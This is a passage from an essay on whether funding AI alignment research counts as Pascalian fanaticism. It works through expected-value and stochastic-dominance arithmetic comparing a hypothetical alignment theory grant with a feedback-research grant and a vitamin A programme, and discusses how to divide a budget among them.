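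The probability this chain gives is too high if it ignores harm, such as the chance that the theory helps someone build dangerous systems sooner. If the grant has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe that would not otherwise have happened, the net difference falls from 3 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000. If the grant is as likely to cause a catastrophe as to prevent one, it is worth nothing, even if the stakes are higher, because higher stakes make the harm worse too.

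### Which of the probabilities have evidence behind them

The 0.3 figure is disputed, but it has the most evidence behind it. The forecasts and incidents described earlier are relevant to it, although most of the forecasts are about extinction.

To estimate the 0.05, the foundation can look at how often similar theories have worked, and the PIBBSS co-founder's experience of intriguing ideas that led to nothing tangible is not encouraging. But the team can produce better evidence during the grant. If the theory is supposed to explain how training gives a system its goals, the team could use it to predict which goals a small model will acquire, then train the model and check. A few failed predictions would be a good reason to lower the 0.05 well before the ten years are up. Successful ones would raise it, though perhaps not by much, since the theory has to work for systems far more capable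 than the small model.

The 0.2 depends on how soon very capable AI arrives and on how developers behave. Researchers' forecasts of when it will arrive vary by decades. Developers readily adopted human feedback, but that method also makes products more useful, so its adoption is weak evidence about whether they would accept a method that delays a product by two years.

The 0.01 has the least evidence behind it, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the grant. The foundation can ask the team what it would do without the money and ask other funders whether they would step in. It could also estimate the figure from the grant's share of the total cost. If the theory will take about $1 billion to finish, $10 million is 1 percent, and 0.01 is reasonable if every dollar is equally likely to be the one that mattered. This estimate fails if the other $990 million never comes,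 since a theory that is 1 percent finished may be useless.

Uncertainty about a probability can raise the estimate. Suppose the foundation's best guess for the fourth factor is 1 percent, but it thinks 0.1 percent and 10 percent are equally likely. Those average about 5 percent, which raises the overall chance from 3 in 100,000 to 15 in 100,000. The arithmetic is correct, but it seems to let a team raise its estimate by being vague. Before using the higher figure, the foundation should ask why 10 percent is as likely as 0.1 percent. The best guess might be as likely to be ten times too low as ten times too high, or 10 percent might only be the largest number that nobody on the team could rule out.

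### What stakes the grant needs

The charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in January 2025 that a vitamin A programme run by Helen Keller Intl saves a life for about 3,500 dollars. At that price, a grant of 10 million dollars saves about 2,860 people. A grant of the same size meant to prevent the deaths of all eight billion people now alive would save as many in expectation if it reduced the probability of those deaths by 2,860 divided by 8 billion, or about 3.6 in 10 million.

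At a chance of 3 in 100,000, or about 42 dollars per life, the theory grant does about 84 times better than the vitamins. The foundation could find that one of its four probabilities was ten times too high and still prefer the grant. If two were ten times too high, the chance would be 3 in 10 million and the grant would be slightly worse than the vitamins.

If the probability is above the break-even point, the foundation doesn't have to count any future people to justify the grant. Critics of astronomical numbers then have nothing to object to in the calculation, although they may still dislike a grant with a 99.997 percent chance of preventing nothing. Below the break-even point, the foundation has to include future generations, but perhaps not very many at first. If the last three probabilities are all ten times too high, the chance is 3 in 100 million, and the grant matches the vitamins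 if about 95 billion lives are at stake. At ten billion lives per century, that is less than a thousand years of human history. At the sceptic's 1 in 100 billion, the grant matches the vitamins only if nearly three million years of human history are at stake.

All of this assumes that failure kills everyone. If it kills a tenth of humanity, the break-even point rises to 3.6 in a million and the theory grant costs about 420 dollars per life saved, still much less than 3,500. A failure that left people alive but permanently powerless would also be terrible, but a count of lives saved would not include that harm.

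### What published estimates imply

Few people have estimated how much a dollar reduces the risk of extinction. Benjamin Todd guessed in 2017 that 100 billion dollars could lower the total risk by one percentage point. In the same year, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated that 250 billion dollars spent on biosecurity could lower the risk of extinction from biotechnology over the next century by at least 1 percent of its starting level. If the risk started at 0.1 percent, it would fall by at least 0.001 percentage points.

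These guesses are old, and neither is about alignment research. In a later calculation about AI, an editor of AI safety research who gives to a malaria charity started with a 6 percent chance that AI destroys the world or removes all humans from it. The editor then assumed that the right interventions would remove a tenth of this risk, and that people had a 10 percent chance of identifying them and a 10 percent chance of carrying them out. On these assumptions, the expected reduction in risk is 6 in 100,000, equivalent to saving 480,000 people alive today. At $4,000 a life, that would justify spending up to $1.92 billion. The editor considered both 10 percent chances too optimistic.

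That calculation gives a maximum worthwhile budget, not a prediction of what the work would cost. But it makes the foundation's chain look generous, because the foundation expects half the reduction in risk for less than a hundredth of the money.

The table applies each estimate to a grant of 10 million dollars, on the assumption that every dollar does the same amount of good.

| Estimate | Reduction in risk | Present lives saved | Cost per life | Lives at stake needed to match the vitamins |
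|---|---|---|---|---|
| The foundation's chain | 3 in 100,000 | 240,000 | $42 | 95 million |
| Todd's 2017 guess | 1 in a million | 8,000 | $1,250 | 2.9 billion |
| Break-even on present lives | 3.6 in 10 million | 2,860 | $3,500 | 8 billion |
| The chain with its last three factors ten times lower | 3 in 100 million | 240 | about $42,000 | 95 billion |
| The 2017 biosecurity estimate, with a 0.1 percent starting risk | 4 in 10 billion | 3 | about $3 million | 7 trillion |

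The two published guesses differ by a factor of 2,500, and the break-even point lies between them. Both are averages over very large budgets. The first 10 million dollars might do much more than the average if a field is small and good projects lack money, or much less if the field needs a large programme before anything works. So these figures don't settle whether a particular alignment grant is justified only if we count benefits to future generations, and a reasonable funder could conclude either that it is or that it isn't.

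### How many future lives are at stake

A funder below the break-even point might appeal to the number of people who could live in the future. If ten billion people live in each century and humanity survives for another billion years, there will be 10^17 future lives. With that number, even the biosecurity estimate comes to about four lives per dollar.

The philosopher David Thorstad has questioned such numbers, partly because surviving this century doesn't guarantee surviving the next one. If every future century carried a 10 percent risk of extinction, humanity would survive for nine more centuries on average after this one. That is 90 billion future lives, about a millionth of 10^17. The population may also stay far below what the Earth or the galaxy could support.

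This is a problem for people who think extinction is likely. If this century and every later one carry the same extinction risk, eliminating this century's risk adds one century of life on average, whether the risk is 1 percent or 50 percent. A higher risk makes prevention more urgent, but it also means the people saved will probably have fewer descendants.

Someone can avoid this conclusion by arguing that humanity is in a "time of perils", an unusually dangerous period that will end once people are wiser or have settled other planets. The idea is somewhat plausible for AI, because a trustworthy system far more capable than people might help prevent later catastrophes. But such a system might arrive alongside many other powerful systems and new weapons, and then the danger would continue.

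Defenders of the time-of-perils idea often say that it doesn't have to be probable. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell argues that even a 1 percent chance of extremely high stakes makes the stakes high in expectation. One percent of 10^17 is a million billion lives, about 10,000 times the total with a constant 10 percent risk. On his blog, Reflective Altruism, Thorstad calls this move the "nontrivial probability gambit". In *Epistemics (Part 10)*, he objects that people who make it assign a substantial probability to the disputed claim without giving significant new evidence for it. Chappell answers that people disagree about which claims start out implausible, and he finds it just as rash to be nearly certain that humanity will never spread beyond Earth.

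Chappell is right that 1 percent isn't a tiny probability, but the foundation has to multiply it by all the others. If the grant has a 3 in 100 million chance of preventing extinction, and there is a 1 percent chance that survival leads to the enormous future, then the grant has a 3 in 10 billion chance of securing that future. Nearly all of the expected value depends on this smaller probability. A funder who describes the bet as having a 3 in 100 million chance leaves out the least likely condition, which is that survival leads to the enormous future.

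*The epistemic challenge to longtermism* (Tarsney, 2023) uses two models to compare work aimed at the far future with work aimed at the near future. Both models account for the difficulty of making a predictable difference further ahead. For someone who simply wants to maximise expected value and doesn't mind relying on minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs, the far future looks like the better choice. But on some plausible views of the world, that advantage depends heavily on probabilities so small that Tarsney calls them Pascalian.

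### One grant or the whole programme

The theory grant looks less like a mugging when considered as part of a larger effort. A voter who raises a candidate's chance of winning by one in ten million could truthfully say that their vote hardly matters, but the candidate would lose if every supporter stayed at home. *Summary*, an outline of Tarsney's working paper *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, notes that efforts to prevent extinction usually have this structure. Humanity already has some chance of surviving, and the work moves a little probability from extinction to survival. For the optimistic funder in the three-world example, the theory grant would raise the chance of success from 79.4 percent to 79.403 percent.

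The mugger's victim is in a different position, because the promised reward almost certainly doesn't exist, whatever the victim does. But the grant still has only a 3 in 100,000 chance of changing the outcome, even if we describe it as a small shift.

Suppose the theory needs 100 grants of 10 million dollars, and the full billion is certain to be decisive if the first three conditions hold. The whole programme then has a 3 in 1,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. It saves 24 million present lives in expectation, still at about 42 dollars each. It would be strange to approve the programme as a sensible bet but reject each grant as fanatical, since the same money funds the same theory. This is a good reason to judge the programme as well as the grant.

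Pooling only changes the fourth probability, though. More grants may help the team finish sooner, but they don't make alignment more likely to be hard or the approach more likely to be sound. If the approach had a one in a billion chance of being sound, instead of 0.05, the billion-dollar programme would have a 6 in 100 billion chance of preventing a catastrophe. Similarly, paying Pascal's mugger a hundred times doesn't make him more likely to be telling the truth.

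The foundation should also pool this grant only with other spending that depends on the same idea, and check that someone will actually provide that money. Alignment research as a whole may have a good chance of preventing a catastrophe, but other teams would contribute most of that chance without this grant. If the foundation pools all of it, a weak project can look good because of the successes of stronger ones.

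Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, argues that when people think about the larger series of decisions that each choice belongs to, all but the most risk-averse would prefer to choose the highest expected value every time. Suppose a funder makes 1,000 unrelated grants, and each time the safe option saves five people for certain while the risky one has a 1 percent chance of saving 1,000. Always choosing the safe option saves 5,000 people, while always choosing the risky one saves 10,000 on average. The risky option also has about a 93 percent chance of saving more than 5,000 people over the whole series, so even a fairly cautious funder should probably choose it each time.

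The argument is weaker at the theory grant's odds. A funder who made 1,000 unrelated grants, each with a 3 in 100,000 chance of success, would spend $10 billion and have only about a 3 percent chance of preventing a catastrophe. Real alignment grants are also related, since many would fail together if alignment turned out to be easy or if developers ignored the results. A long series makes the outcome of ordinary risky projects fairly predictable, but it can't do the same for extinction, which humanity faces at most once.

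### Uncertainty about the rest of the universe

In *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, Tarsney (2026) gives a more surprising argument for taking long shots, which doesn't need a series of bets. It uses stochastic dominance, the principle behind Wilkinson's example about ancient Egypt. This principle favours one option over another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some. Tarsney argues that in practice any view that accepts a minimal principle of this kind must very often rank options by expected value.

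As in the Egypt example, people are very unsure how much value the world contains apart from anything they can affect, and a vast prize can make up a shortfall that a small sure gain cannot. When the prize is much larger than the uncertainty, the long shot dominates if roughly:

probability of success > sure gain / spread of the uncertainty

The spread is the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the possible totals. If it is a billion lives, the threshold for a 10 million dollar grant is 2,860 divided by a billion, or about 3 in a million. The foundation's 3 in 100,000 is about ten times the threshold, so even someone who dislikes risk should prefer the theory grant to the vitamins. Todd's guess of 1 in a million is below the threshold, so under that guess the funder could rationally choose either.

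A billion lives is a cautious figure for the spread. Tarsney argues that uncertainty about how many humans have lived, and how well, alone amounts to billions of lives. Animals make the uncertainty far larger, since nobody knows how many there have been or whether their lives were good overall. A wider spread lowers the threshold, but the grant must still have the higher expected value. So the result supports a grant below the present-lives break-even point only if the funder also counts future people. Tarsney finds that estimates for work on extinction risk fall on both sides of the threshold, and he thinks a careful analysis would probably put such work above it.

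The principle becomes less strict as the chance of success shrinks. Suppose a person is 95 percent sure that the value they can't affect is within 500 lives of their best guess. They can do nothing, or take a gamble with a 50 percent chance of losing one life and a smaller chance of saving two. Expected value favours the gamble once the chance of saving two exceeds 25 percent, and stochastic dominance requires it from about 25.2 percent. If the gamble could save 2,000 lives instead of two, expected value favours it from 0.025 percent, but stochastic dominance doesn't require it until the chance reaches about 0.3 percent, twelve times the expected-value threshold.

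The result also requires the probability of extreme totals to fall off fairly slowly. On a bell curve it falls so fast that a total below some very low level is almost certainly only just below it. A small sure gain would then raise the total to that level more often than a long shot would, so the long shot could not dominate. Tarsney replies that nobody has grounds for such confidence about the universe, and that even a small credence in a slower fall makes the overall distribution fall off slowly enough for his result.

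A more basic objection is that a funder may care about what their own money achieves, not about the total value of a universe that contains ancient mammals and perhaps aliens. For that funder, uncertainty about everything else is irrelevant, and the theory grant still has a 3 in 100,000 chance of achieving anything. The result is most persuasive to people who already think that all lives count equally and that their value adds up, as many people who make large-scale arguments about extinction do.

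Stochastic dominance doesn't require people to accept every long shot. There is always a tiny chance that a person is carrying an undetected disease that could wipe out humanity. If the future is large enough, maximising expected value might require that person to avoid restaurants and wear full protective equipment to work every day. But the probability is so far below Tarsney's threshold that stochastic dominance doesn't require these precautions, however many future lives are at stake.

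## When seeking leverage becomes fanaticism

A foundation that funds the theory team instead of a vitamin programme gives up nearly 3,000 lives that its money would almost certainly have saved. If the alternative is the feedback team, the foundation instead gives up a small chance of preventing the same catastrophe that the theory is supposed to prevent.

### When both grants could prevent the same catastrophe

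Suppose the theory grant has a 2 in a million chance of preventing the catastrophe and the feedback grant has a 1 in a million chance. If preventing it is worth V, the theory grant is worth 2V/1,000,000 and the feedback grant is worth V/1,000,000. The theory grant is worth twice as much whether V is eight billion lives or 10^17. Assuming a larger future doesn't make the theory grant look better relative to the feedback grant, because the value of both grows in the same proportion.

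By Wilkinson's definition, a fanatic gives up a certain good for a tiny chance of a much larger one. Wilkinson doesn't discuss alignment grants, but the definition implies that the foundation's choice here isn't fanatical. The two goods are equally large, so the foundation isn't accepting a lower probability to get a larger one. Preferring two chances in a trillion to one chance in a trillion of the same good wouldn't be fanatical either.

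People who reject fanaticism should agree, because nearly all of them accept stochastic dominance. By that principle, the theory grant is better because it makes the good outcome more likely and the bad one less likely. Wilkinson points out that people can accept the principle and still dislike risk. Anyone who rejects the principle has to think that replacing a possible outcome with a better one might not improve a gamble, or that something matters besides how good and how likely the outcomes are.

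This means the choice between the two teams isn't fanatical, but funding either of them could still be a bad use of money. If a board has set aside 10 million dollars for alignment, the employee who picks the team with the better chance isn't being fanatical, but the board might have been when it decided how to split its money between alignment and malaria.

### When the stakes differ

The stakes no longer cancel if one team claims a larger prize. The theory team might say that people who fully understood how AI systems get their goals could build a future a thousand times better than one in which developers merely avoided disaster. Suppose the theory grant has a 1 in 100 million chance of working and the feedback grant a 4 in a million chance. The feedback grant is 400 times better if the prizes are equal, but accepting the theory team's claim makes the theory grant two and a half times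 better. If the foundation funds theory on this basis, it accepts a much lower probability for the sake of a larger prize, and it needs a good argument that the prize is 1,000 times larger.

Published estimates of such differences are far smaller. Forethought estimates that a future without an AI takeover would be 55 to 90 percent more valuable if AI research is fully automated by 2035 than by 2045, mainly because it expects authoritarian governments to have more influence later. A future worth 90 percent more could justify accepting a probability a little over half as high, but not one 400 times lower.

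The stakes also differ if the alternative grant has nothing to do with alignment. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) recommend putting the far future first and ask whether doing so is fanatical. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of their paper applies this worry to alignment, saying that it might seem fanatical to spend a billion dollars on a 1-in-100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe when the money could almost certainly help many people now.

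Greaves and MacAskill call fanaticism one of the most plausible ways for their argument to fail, but they tentatively conclude that the argument doesn't fail in this way. They note that wearing a cycle helmet doesn't seem fanatical, although a 35-mile ride carries only about a one-in-a-million risk of death. They suggest that a billion dollars of careful spending would lower the risk of an AI catastrophe by at least 1 in 100,000, which is ten times the cyclist's risk of death.

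People reasonably wear helmets because of such probabilities, but it doesn't follow that the billion dollars is well spent. A helmet is cheap, while a billion dollars would save about 286,000 people at the vitamin programme's cost per life saved. A 1-in-100,000 chance of saving everyone alive would save only 80,000 people in expectation.

Greaves and MacAskill are less sure about individual donors. If 10,000 dollars has a proportional share of the billion's effect, it lowers the risk by only one in ten billion, and they doubt that many everyday decisions rely on such a small probability without seeming fanatical. A commenter replying to Thornley made the related point that people who argue about AI risk are often asking what the world should do, not what one person's actions would change. By the same proportional reasoning, a grant of 10 million dollars lowers the risk by one in ten million.

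### The credence at which the preference reverses

Suppose there are only two kinds of world, an easy one where the chance of success is 99 percent and a hard one where it is 50 percent. The feedback grant adds progress only in the easy world, and the theory grant adds the same amount only in the hard world. Let that amount be 0.0004 on the logistic curve, which raises the chance of success in the hard world by 1 in 10,000, the foundation's original estimate.

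The table gives each grant's chances in a million of preventing a catastrophe. The last column gives those chances if easy worlds succeed 99.99 percent of the time.

| Credence in the hard world | Theory grant | Feedback grant (easy worlds succeed 99%) | Feedback grant (easy worlds succeed 99.99%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 2.0 | 0.02 |
| 10% | 10 | 3.6 | 0.04 |
| 1% | 1 | 3.9 | 0.04 |
| 0.01% | 0.01 | 4.0 | 0.04 |

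If the foundation's credence in the hard world is 10 percent, the easy world is nine times as likely, but the theory grant is nearly three times as likely as the feedback grant to prevent a catastrophe. By choosing the theory grant, the foundation is betting on the less likely world, as a critic can truthfully say, but it is also choosing the grant with the better chance of making a difference.

The feedback grant becomes the better choice when the credence c falls below about 3.8 percent, the point where c × 0.25 = (1 − c) × 0.0099. At 1 percent it is about four times as good as the theory team, and at 0.01 percent about 400 times as good. A funder who still prefers the theory team at those credences needs a reason other than leverage.

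If easy worlds succeed 99.99 percent of the time, the preference reverses only when the probability of the hard world falls below about 0.04 percent. A funder could give the hard world one chance in 1,000 and still choose the theory team. The threshold is this low because the feedback grant has become almost useless, while the theory grant is no better than before.

At a credence of 0.04 percent, either grant would in expectation save about 320 people now alive, at about 31,000 dollars each. That is roughly nine times what the vitamin programme pays per life. The theory grant becomes worse than the vitamins once the credence drops below about 0.36 percent. Between 0.36 and 0.04 percent, the theory team is the better of the two alignment teams, but the vitamins are better than both unless the foundation counts future people.

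The 3.8 percent figure doesn't depend on how much progress the money buys, as long as both teams make the same amount, but the comparison with vitamins does. If 10 million dollars buys only a tenth of the assumed progress, the theory grant falls behind the vitamins at about 3.6 percent instead of 0.36 percent.

### Conditions that pile up

A plan that needs five independent conditions, each 30 percent likely, has about a 0.24 percent chance of meeting them all. None of the five sounds far-fetched, so a planner can easily add them one at a time without noticing how unlikely the plan has become.

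One alignment researcher reasons that if alignment is hard and very capable AI arrives soon, people are probably dead whatever they do. The researcher therefore works on worlds in which alignment is hard and AI arrives late. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that alignment is hard and an independent 30 percent chance that AI arrives late, which gives the researcher's chosen world a probability of 9 percent. Suppose also that the chance of success is 50 percent in that world, 1 percent if alignment is hard and AI arrives early, and 99 percent if alignment is easy. If the log-odds of success rose by the same small amount in every world, about 71 percent of the benefit would come from the chosen world. Ignoring worlds where alignment is hard and AI arrives early would lose less than 7 percent of the benefit, so setting them aside is reasonable.

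Suppose the work also requires the researcher to have chosen the right approach, again with a probability of 30 percent. The probability that all three conditions hold is then 2.7 percent, and the work is about as valuable as an equal gain in the easy world. A fourth condition with the same probability makes the easy-world work more than three times as valuable, and a fifth makes it more than 11 times as valuable.

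Some conditions apply to both teams, however. If developers ignore safety research, neither the theory nor the improved feedback will help, so that condition lowers both grants' chances and cancels out of the comparison between them. The foundation should count only the conditions that the theory needs and the feedback doesn't when it compares the two teams, but all of the theory's conditions when it compares the theory with vitamins.

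Real conditions also tend to be correlated. If meeting the first one raised the probability of each of the others to 60 percent, the chance of meeting all five would be 3.9 percent instead of 0.24 percent. A critic who multiplies five low probabilities should therefore check that each is the probability of meeting that condition given that the earlier ones are met.

Other conditions may turn out to be unnecessary. Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, argues that slow theoretical work can be useful even if very capable AI arrives soon, because AI systems that do research could continue it. Without an unfinished theory to point those systems towards, people would have to rely more on the systems' own judgement about what to study.

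The commenter Charbel-Raphaël agreed that some thought is probably better than none, but guessed that short timelines make such research about ten times less useful. He also worried that a flawed theory might entrench bad ideas in the systems that inherit it. If progress would otherwise matter equally on short and long timelines, his guess raises the 30 percent factor for late arrival to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 37 percent. Nesov's argument then strengthens the theory team's case a little, but most of the theory's value still depends on having more time.

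Forethought says funders have a separate reason to favour somewhat longer timelines, because large sums are hard to spend well quickly. But it thinks researchers who can start work immediately probably have more influence if AI arrives soon.

### Living in the convenient world

Pessimists also add a condition each time they assume away a piece of bad news, as Coral warned Amber in Yudkowsky's dialogue. Yudkowsky later advised pessimists to "die with dignity", by which he meant improving humanity's odds of survival, however poor, without pretending they are better than they are. If humanity survives, he expects it to be because people worked on the problem as they actually saw it and were ready when something unexpectedly went well.

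*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* agrees with much of this but calls the slogan demotivating. Its alternative comes from the card game Magic: The Gathering, where "outs" are the few cards that could still win the game for a player who is losing badly. The essay distinguishes comfortable assumptions, which merely make planning easier, from things that have to go right on any path to survival. It treats working on one of those necessary things as legitimate even if the rest of the plan will probably fail.

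That distinction helps us judge the theory team. The team can't make AI arrive late, so relying on late arrival is an assumption. But understanding how training gives a system its goals may be one of the things necessary for anyone to succeed in a hard world. If so, the theory's low chance of success is partly a low chance that anyone succeeds.

Unlike Magic players, who know which cards are in their deck, funders have no list of their outs. One commenter warned that people who play to the outs they can think of may ruin others they haven't noticed. Another argued that if one of the outs is that the next few turns go better than expected, ordinary good play is nearly always better than a desperate gamble. For a pessimist about alignment, one such out is that the problem is easier than it looks.

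Yudkowsky's unit of dignity, the logarithm of the odds of survival, can also mislead funders. On this scale, improving the odds from one in a million to two in a million counts as much as improving them from 1:1 to 2:1. This does no harm if the funder applies it to humanity's overall chance, because whatever raises the probability also raises the log odds. But a funder who scored each possible world separately and averaged the scores would value a unit of progress equally in near-hopeless worlds and in middling ones, so leverage would no longer be a reason to favor middling worlds.

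The probabilities of separate unlikely failures can add up. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, Shlegeris mentions the possibility that a terrorist joins the people who label an AI system's training data and poisons it. He thinks this is unlikely, but that there are probably 100 other scenarios about as plausible. If each of 100 such failures had an independent 0.1 percent chance, the chance of at least one would be nearly 10 percent. A programme to stop most of them therefore looks like ordinary caution, even though a grant to stop just one looks oddly specific. The theory plan's probabilities multiply instead, because the plan fails if any one of its conditions fails.

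### Four signs of fanaticism

A funder's choice can look fanatical from the outside without being so. Four signs make the charge more credible, although none of them proves it:

1. The choice survives any fall in credence, as long as someone raises the stakes to match.
2. The grant is worthwhile only if the stakes are astronomical.
3. The probability depends on a theory that the funder scarcely believes.
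4. No evidence would make the funder give less.

Raising the stakes to match a lower credence comes closest to Wilkinson's definition of fanaticism. The foundation's board did this when it responded to the sceptic's lower estimate by counting future lives. There may be good reasons to count those lives, but those reasons applied equally before the sceptic gave a lower estimate. A foundation can guard against this by writing down its estimate of the stakes before anyone estimates the probability.

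Once the stakes are fixed, even someone who maximises expected value will reject a long shot if its probability is low enough. Greaves and MacAskill give a pessimistic case with 10^14 expected future people, a 0.001 percent chance of an AI catastrophe, and a billion dollars that removes 0.001 percent of that risk. The spending would save only 0.001 lives per 100 dollars, fewer than malaria nets would save. They consider this combination of numbers unreasonable, though they admit that the issue is contentious and that there is little objective guidance. Someone who accepted the numbers and bought the nets would still be maximising expected value.

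Claims also stop being believable once the stakes get high enough. Kaczmarek points out that a mugger who keeps increasing the reward eventually has to claim something that contradicts the victim's basic understanding of the world. Likewise, a board that raises its estimate of the lives at stake from ten billion to 10^17 is assuming that humanity lasts for about a billion years, so it should assign the larger estimate a lower probability.

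A foundation can easily check whether the case for a grant depends on astronomical stakes by repeating the calculation with only the people now alive. The result is hard to interpret without knowing the grant's probability of success. The case for a grant with a 1 percent chance of securing trillions of future lives might depend entirely on future people, but few would call a 1 percent chance Pascalian. This dependence is more worrying when the stakes have to be enormous because the probability is minute.

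A funder can check for the sign about scarcely believed theories by asking what they would have to be wrong about if the theory were true. Kaczmarek imagines discovering that invisible goblins, not gravity, pull objects to the ground. Rockets would still need fuel and bees would still pollinate flowers, but he would have been fundamentally confused about how the world works. Alignment could be hard without a discovery like that. Developers already see models learn behaviour that nobody wanted, and nothing supernatural is needed for the problem to get worse as models improve. A particular proposal could still be outlandish, such as one that would work only if a single short equation described every possible mind.

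A person can ignore evidence without being a fanatic, since people can be just as stubborn about something they consider 90 percent likely. But the two often go together, because if any probability is enough to justify the funding, evidence that lowers the probability won't change the decision. The foundation could ask the theory team which failed prediction would lead the team to request less money, and be suspicious if it can't name one.

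Even funders with good intentions need to be open to changing their minds. Greaves and MacAskill describe people in the Middle Ages who wanted to benefit the far future but had no idea how important science would be. They might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by violence. Greaves and MacAskill think an expected-value calculation can allow for such ignorance by including a catch-all possibility for everything the person hasn't thought of. A funder who does this should still expect to learn things that call for a different grant.

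### Three funders

Suppose three funders accept the two-world case, with a 99 percent chance of success in the easy world. Their credences in the hard world are 40, 5 and 0.1 percent, and all three prefer the theory team.

For the funder at 40 percent, the theory grant has a 40 in a million chance of preventing a catastrophe, compared with about 2.4 in a million for the feedback grant. In expectation, the theory grant would save 320,000 people now alive, at about $31 each, so the case for it doesn't depend on counting future generations. The funder's credence would have to fall by a factor of ten before they preferred the feedback grant, which gives them a clear point at which to change their mind.

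The critic's best answer is that the two teams won't make equal progress. If the feedback team makes even a fifth as much progress in the hard world, as in the three-world example, the theory team would need better than a one-in-four chance of producing its promised gain to be the better choice. If the critic is right, this funder should support the feedback team, but the funder's mistake was overestimating the theory team, which had nothing to do with enormous stakes.

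At a credence of 5 percent, the choice is close. The theory grant has a 5 in a million chance and the feedback grant about 3.8 in a million. Counting only present lives, the theory grant still costs a reasonable 250 dollars per life. But a critic can say that nobody knows these numbers well enough to choose between the teams. The preference would reverse if the credence were 3 percent, or if easy worlds succeeded 98.5 percent of the time instead of 99. The funder can accept this and still pick the theory team, though without claiming that leverage clearly favours it, because a small error would reduce the chance of success by only about one in a million.

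The funder's response to new evidence is more revealing. Suppose a new experiment lowers the credence to 2.5 percent. A funder who follows the evidence would switch to the feedback team. But the funder might instead justify keeping the grant by adding that a theoretical solution would also make the future twice as good. That claim might be true, but if it appeared only after the experiment, the critic has good reason to suspect that the funder would have made the same decision whatever the result.

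The funder at 0.1 percent gives the theory grant a 0.1 in a million chance, so the feedback grant is about 40 times better. They could still justify the theory grant by claiming that it would lead to a future more than 40 times as good, but then they would be accepting a lower probability in exchange for a better outcome.

They could also argue that ordinary methods succeed 99.99 percent of the time in easy worlds. The theory grant would then be two and a half times as likely to matter as the feedback grant. It would save only 800 present lives in expectation, at 12,500 dollars each, and would match the vitamins only if about 29 billion lives were at stake. That is the eight billion people now alive plus everyone born in about the next two centuries, which is not an astronomical number. The grant's chance of mattering is 1 in 10 million, the same as Greaves and MacAskill's lower estimate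 implies for a grant of this size. For both reasons, even this funder may not be a fanatic.

The critic does better to dispute the 0.1 percent estimate. Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* argues that evidence usually isn't fine-grained enough to give very unlikely outcomes definite probabilities, and that people sometimes have good reason to round those probabilities down to 0. This differs from a rule of ignoring any probability below some cut-off, even when it is known precisely. The critic can say that the funder has no evidence that distinguishes 0.1 percent from 0.01 percent, and at 0.01 percent the theory grant is worse than the feedback grant even on the funder's own assumption about easy worlds.

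That assumption is just as hard to defend, because nobody has enough experience with very capable AI to know that ordinary methods would fail only once in 10,000 easy worlds. If they failed once in 1,000, the feedback grant would be about four times as good as the theory grant. The funder's case therefore depends on knowing two very small probabilities, and a modest error in either would reverse it.

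This funder would do better to doubt their own credence. If they think there is a 10 percent chance that a colleague who says 20 percent is right, and otherwise keep their own figure, their credence rises to about 2.1 percent. The theory grant then costs about 600 dollars per present life, well below the price of the vitamins. The feedback grant is still the better buy if easy worlds succeed 99 percent of the time. Either way, the funder and the critic would be arguing about whether the colleague's judgement deserves that much weight, and the number of future lives would be irrelevant.

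## Whether to concentrate the money or spread it

The foundation may be right to choose the theory team for its next grant and still be wrong to give that team its whole budget. If the team has already hired everyone it wants, another 10 million dollars may do less good there than 1 million would do for the feedback team. Giving the theory team everything would then be a mistake about how to divide money, but it wouldn't be fanatical. A charity could make the same mistake with a reliable intervention, for example by sending more bednets to a village where every bed already has one.

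Spreading money doesn't prevent fanaticism either. Someone who divided their savings equally among ten strangers, each promising 10^100 happy days, would have a diversified portfolio, but each payment would still be a case of Pascal's mugging.

### How quickly returns diminish

In the three-world example, a small gain in progress did 86 percent of its good in the hard world, 12 percent in the easy world and 2 percent in the near-hopeless one. These percentages can serve as weights for dividing a budget. Suppose each kind of research helps only in its own world, and a given sum buys as much progress in one area as in another. If h, e and n are the shares of the budget that go to research for the hard, easy and near-hopeless worlds, and f(x) is the progress that a share x buys, then:

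benefit = 0.86 × f(h) + 0.12 × f(e) + 0.02 × f(n)

If the last dollar does more good in one area than in another, the funder should move money towards the first. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) describes this as the traditional way of thinking at Coefficient, the largest funder of AI safety. The best split therefore depends on how quickly returns diminish:

- **Constant returns**, f(x) = x. A dollar always does most good in the hard world, so everything goes there.
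- **Logarithmic returns**, f(x) = log x. Each doubling of the money buys the same extra progress. The good done by the last dollar is proportional to the area's weight divided by its share, so the shares should match the weights.
- **Square-root returns**, f(x) = √x. Four times the money buys twice the progress. The good done by the last dollar is proportional to the weight divided by the square root of the share, so the shares should match the squares of the weights. Those are 0.7396, 0.0144 and 0.0004, which puts about 98 percent into hard-world research.

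In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient), guessed that for causes like AI risk, ten times as much money might accomplish only about twice as much. If so, progress grows roughly as the money to the power 0.3, and the shares should be proportional to the weights raised to the power 1.43.

| Returns to money | Hard-world research | Easy-world research | Near-hopeless-world research |
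|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Square-root | 98% | 1.9% | 0.05% |
| Karnofsky's guess | 94% | 5.6% | 0.4% |
| Logarithmic | 86% | 12% | 2% |

Putting everything into hard-world research would be a small mistake in this example. It loses about 1 percent of the achievable benefit under square-root returns and about 4 percent under Karnofsky's guess. An even three-way split loses about 34 and 20 percent. (The logarithmic formula can't price total concentration, because it treats an area with no money as infinitely bad.)

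One rule of thumb is to divide the money in proportion to credences, with 70 percent for the easy world, 20 percent for the hard one and 10 percent for the near-hopeless one. Under square-root returns, this loses about 43 percent of the achievable benefit. The rule doesn't account for leverage, so most of the money goes to the easy world, where success is already 99 percent likely.

### What other funders already pay for

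The percentages in the table are for everyone's spending together. A single funder has to start from what the others have done.

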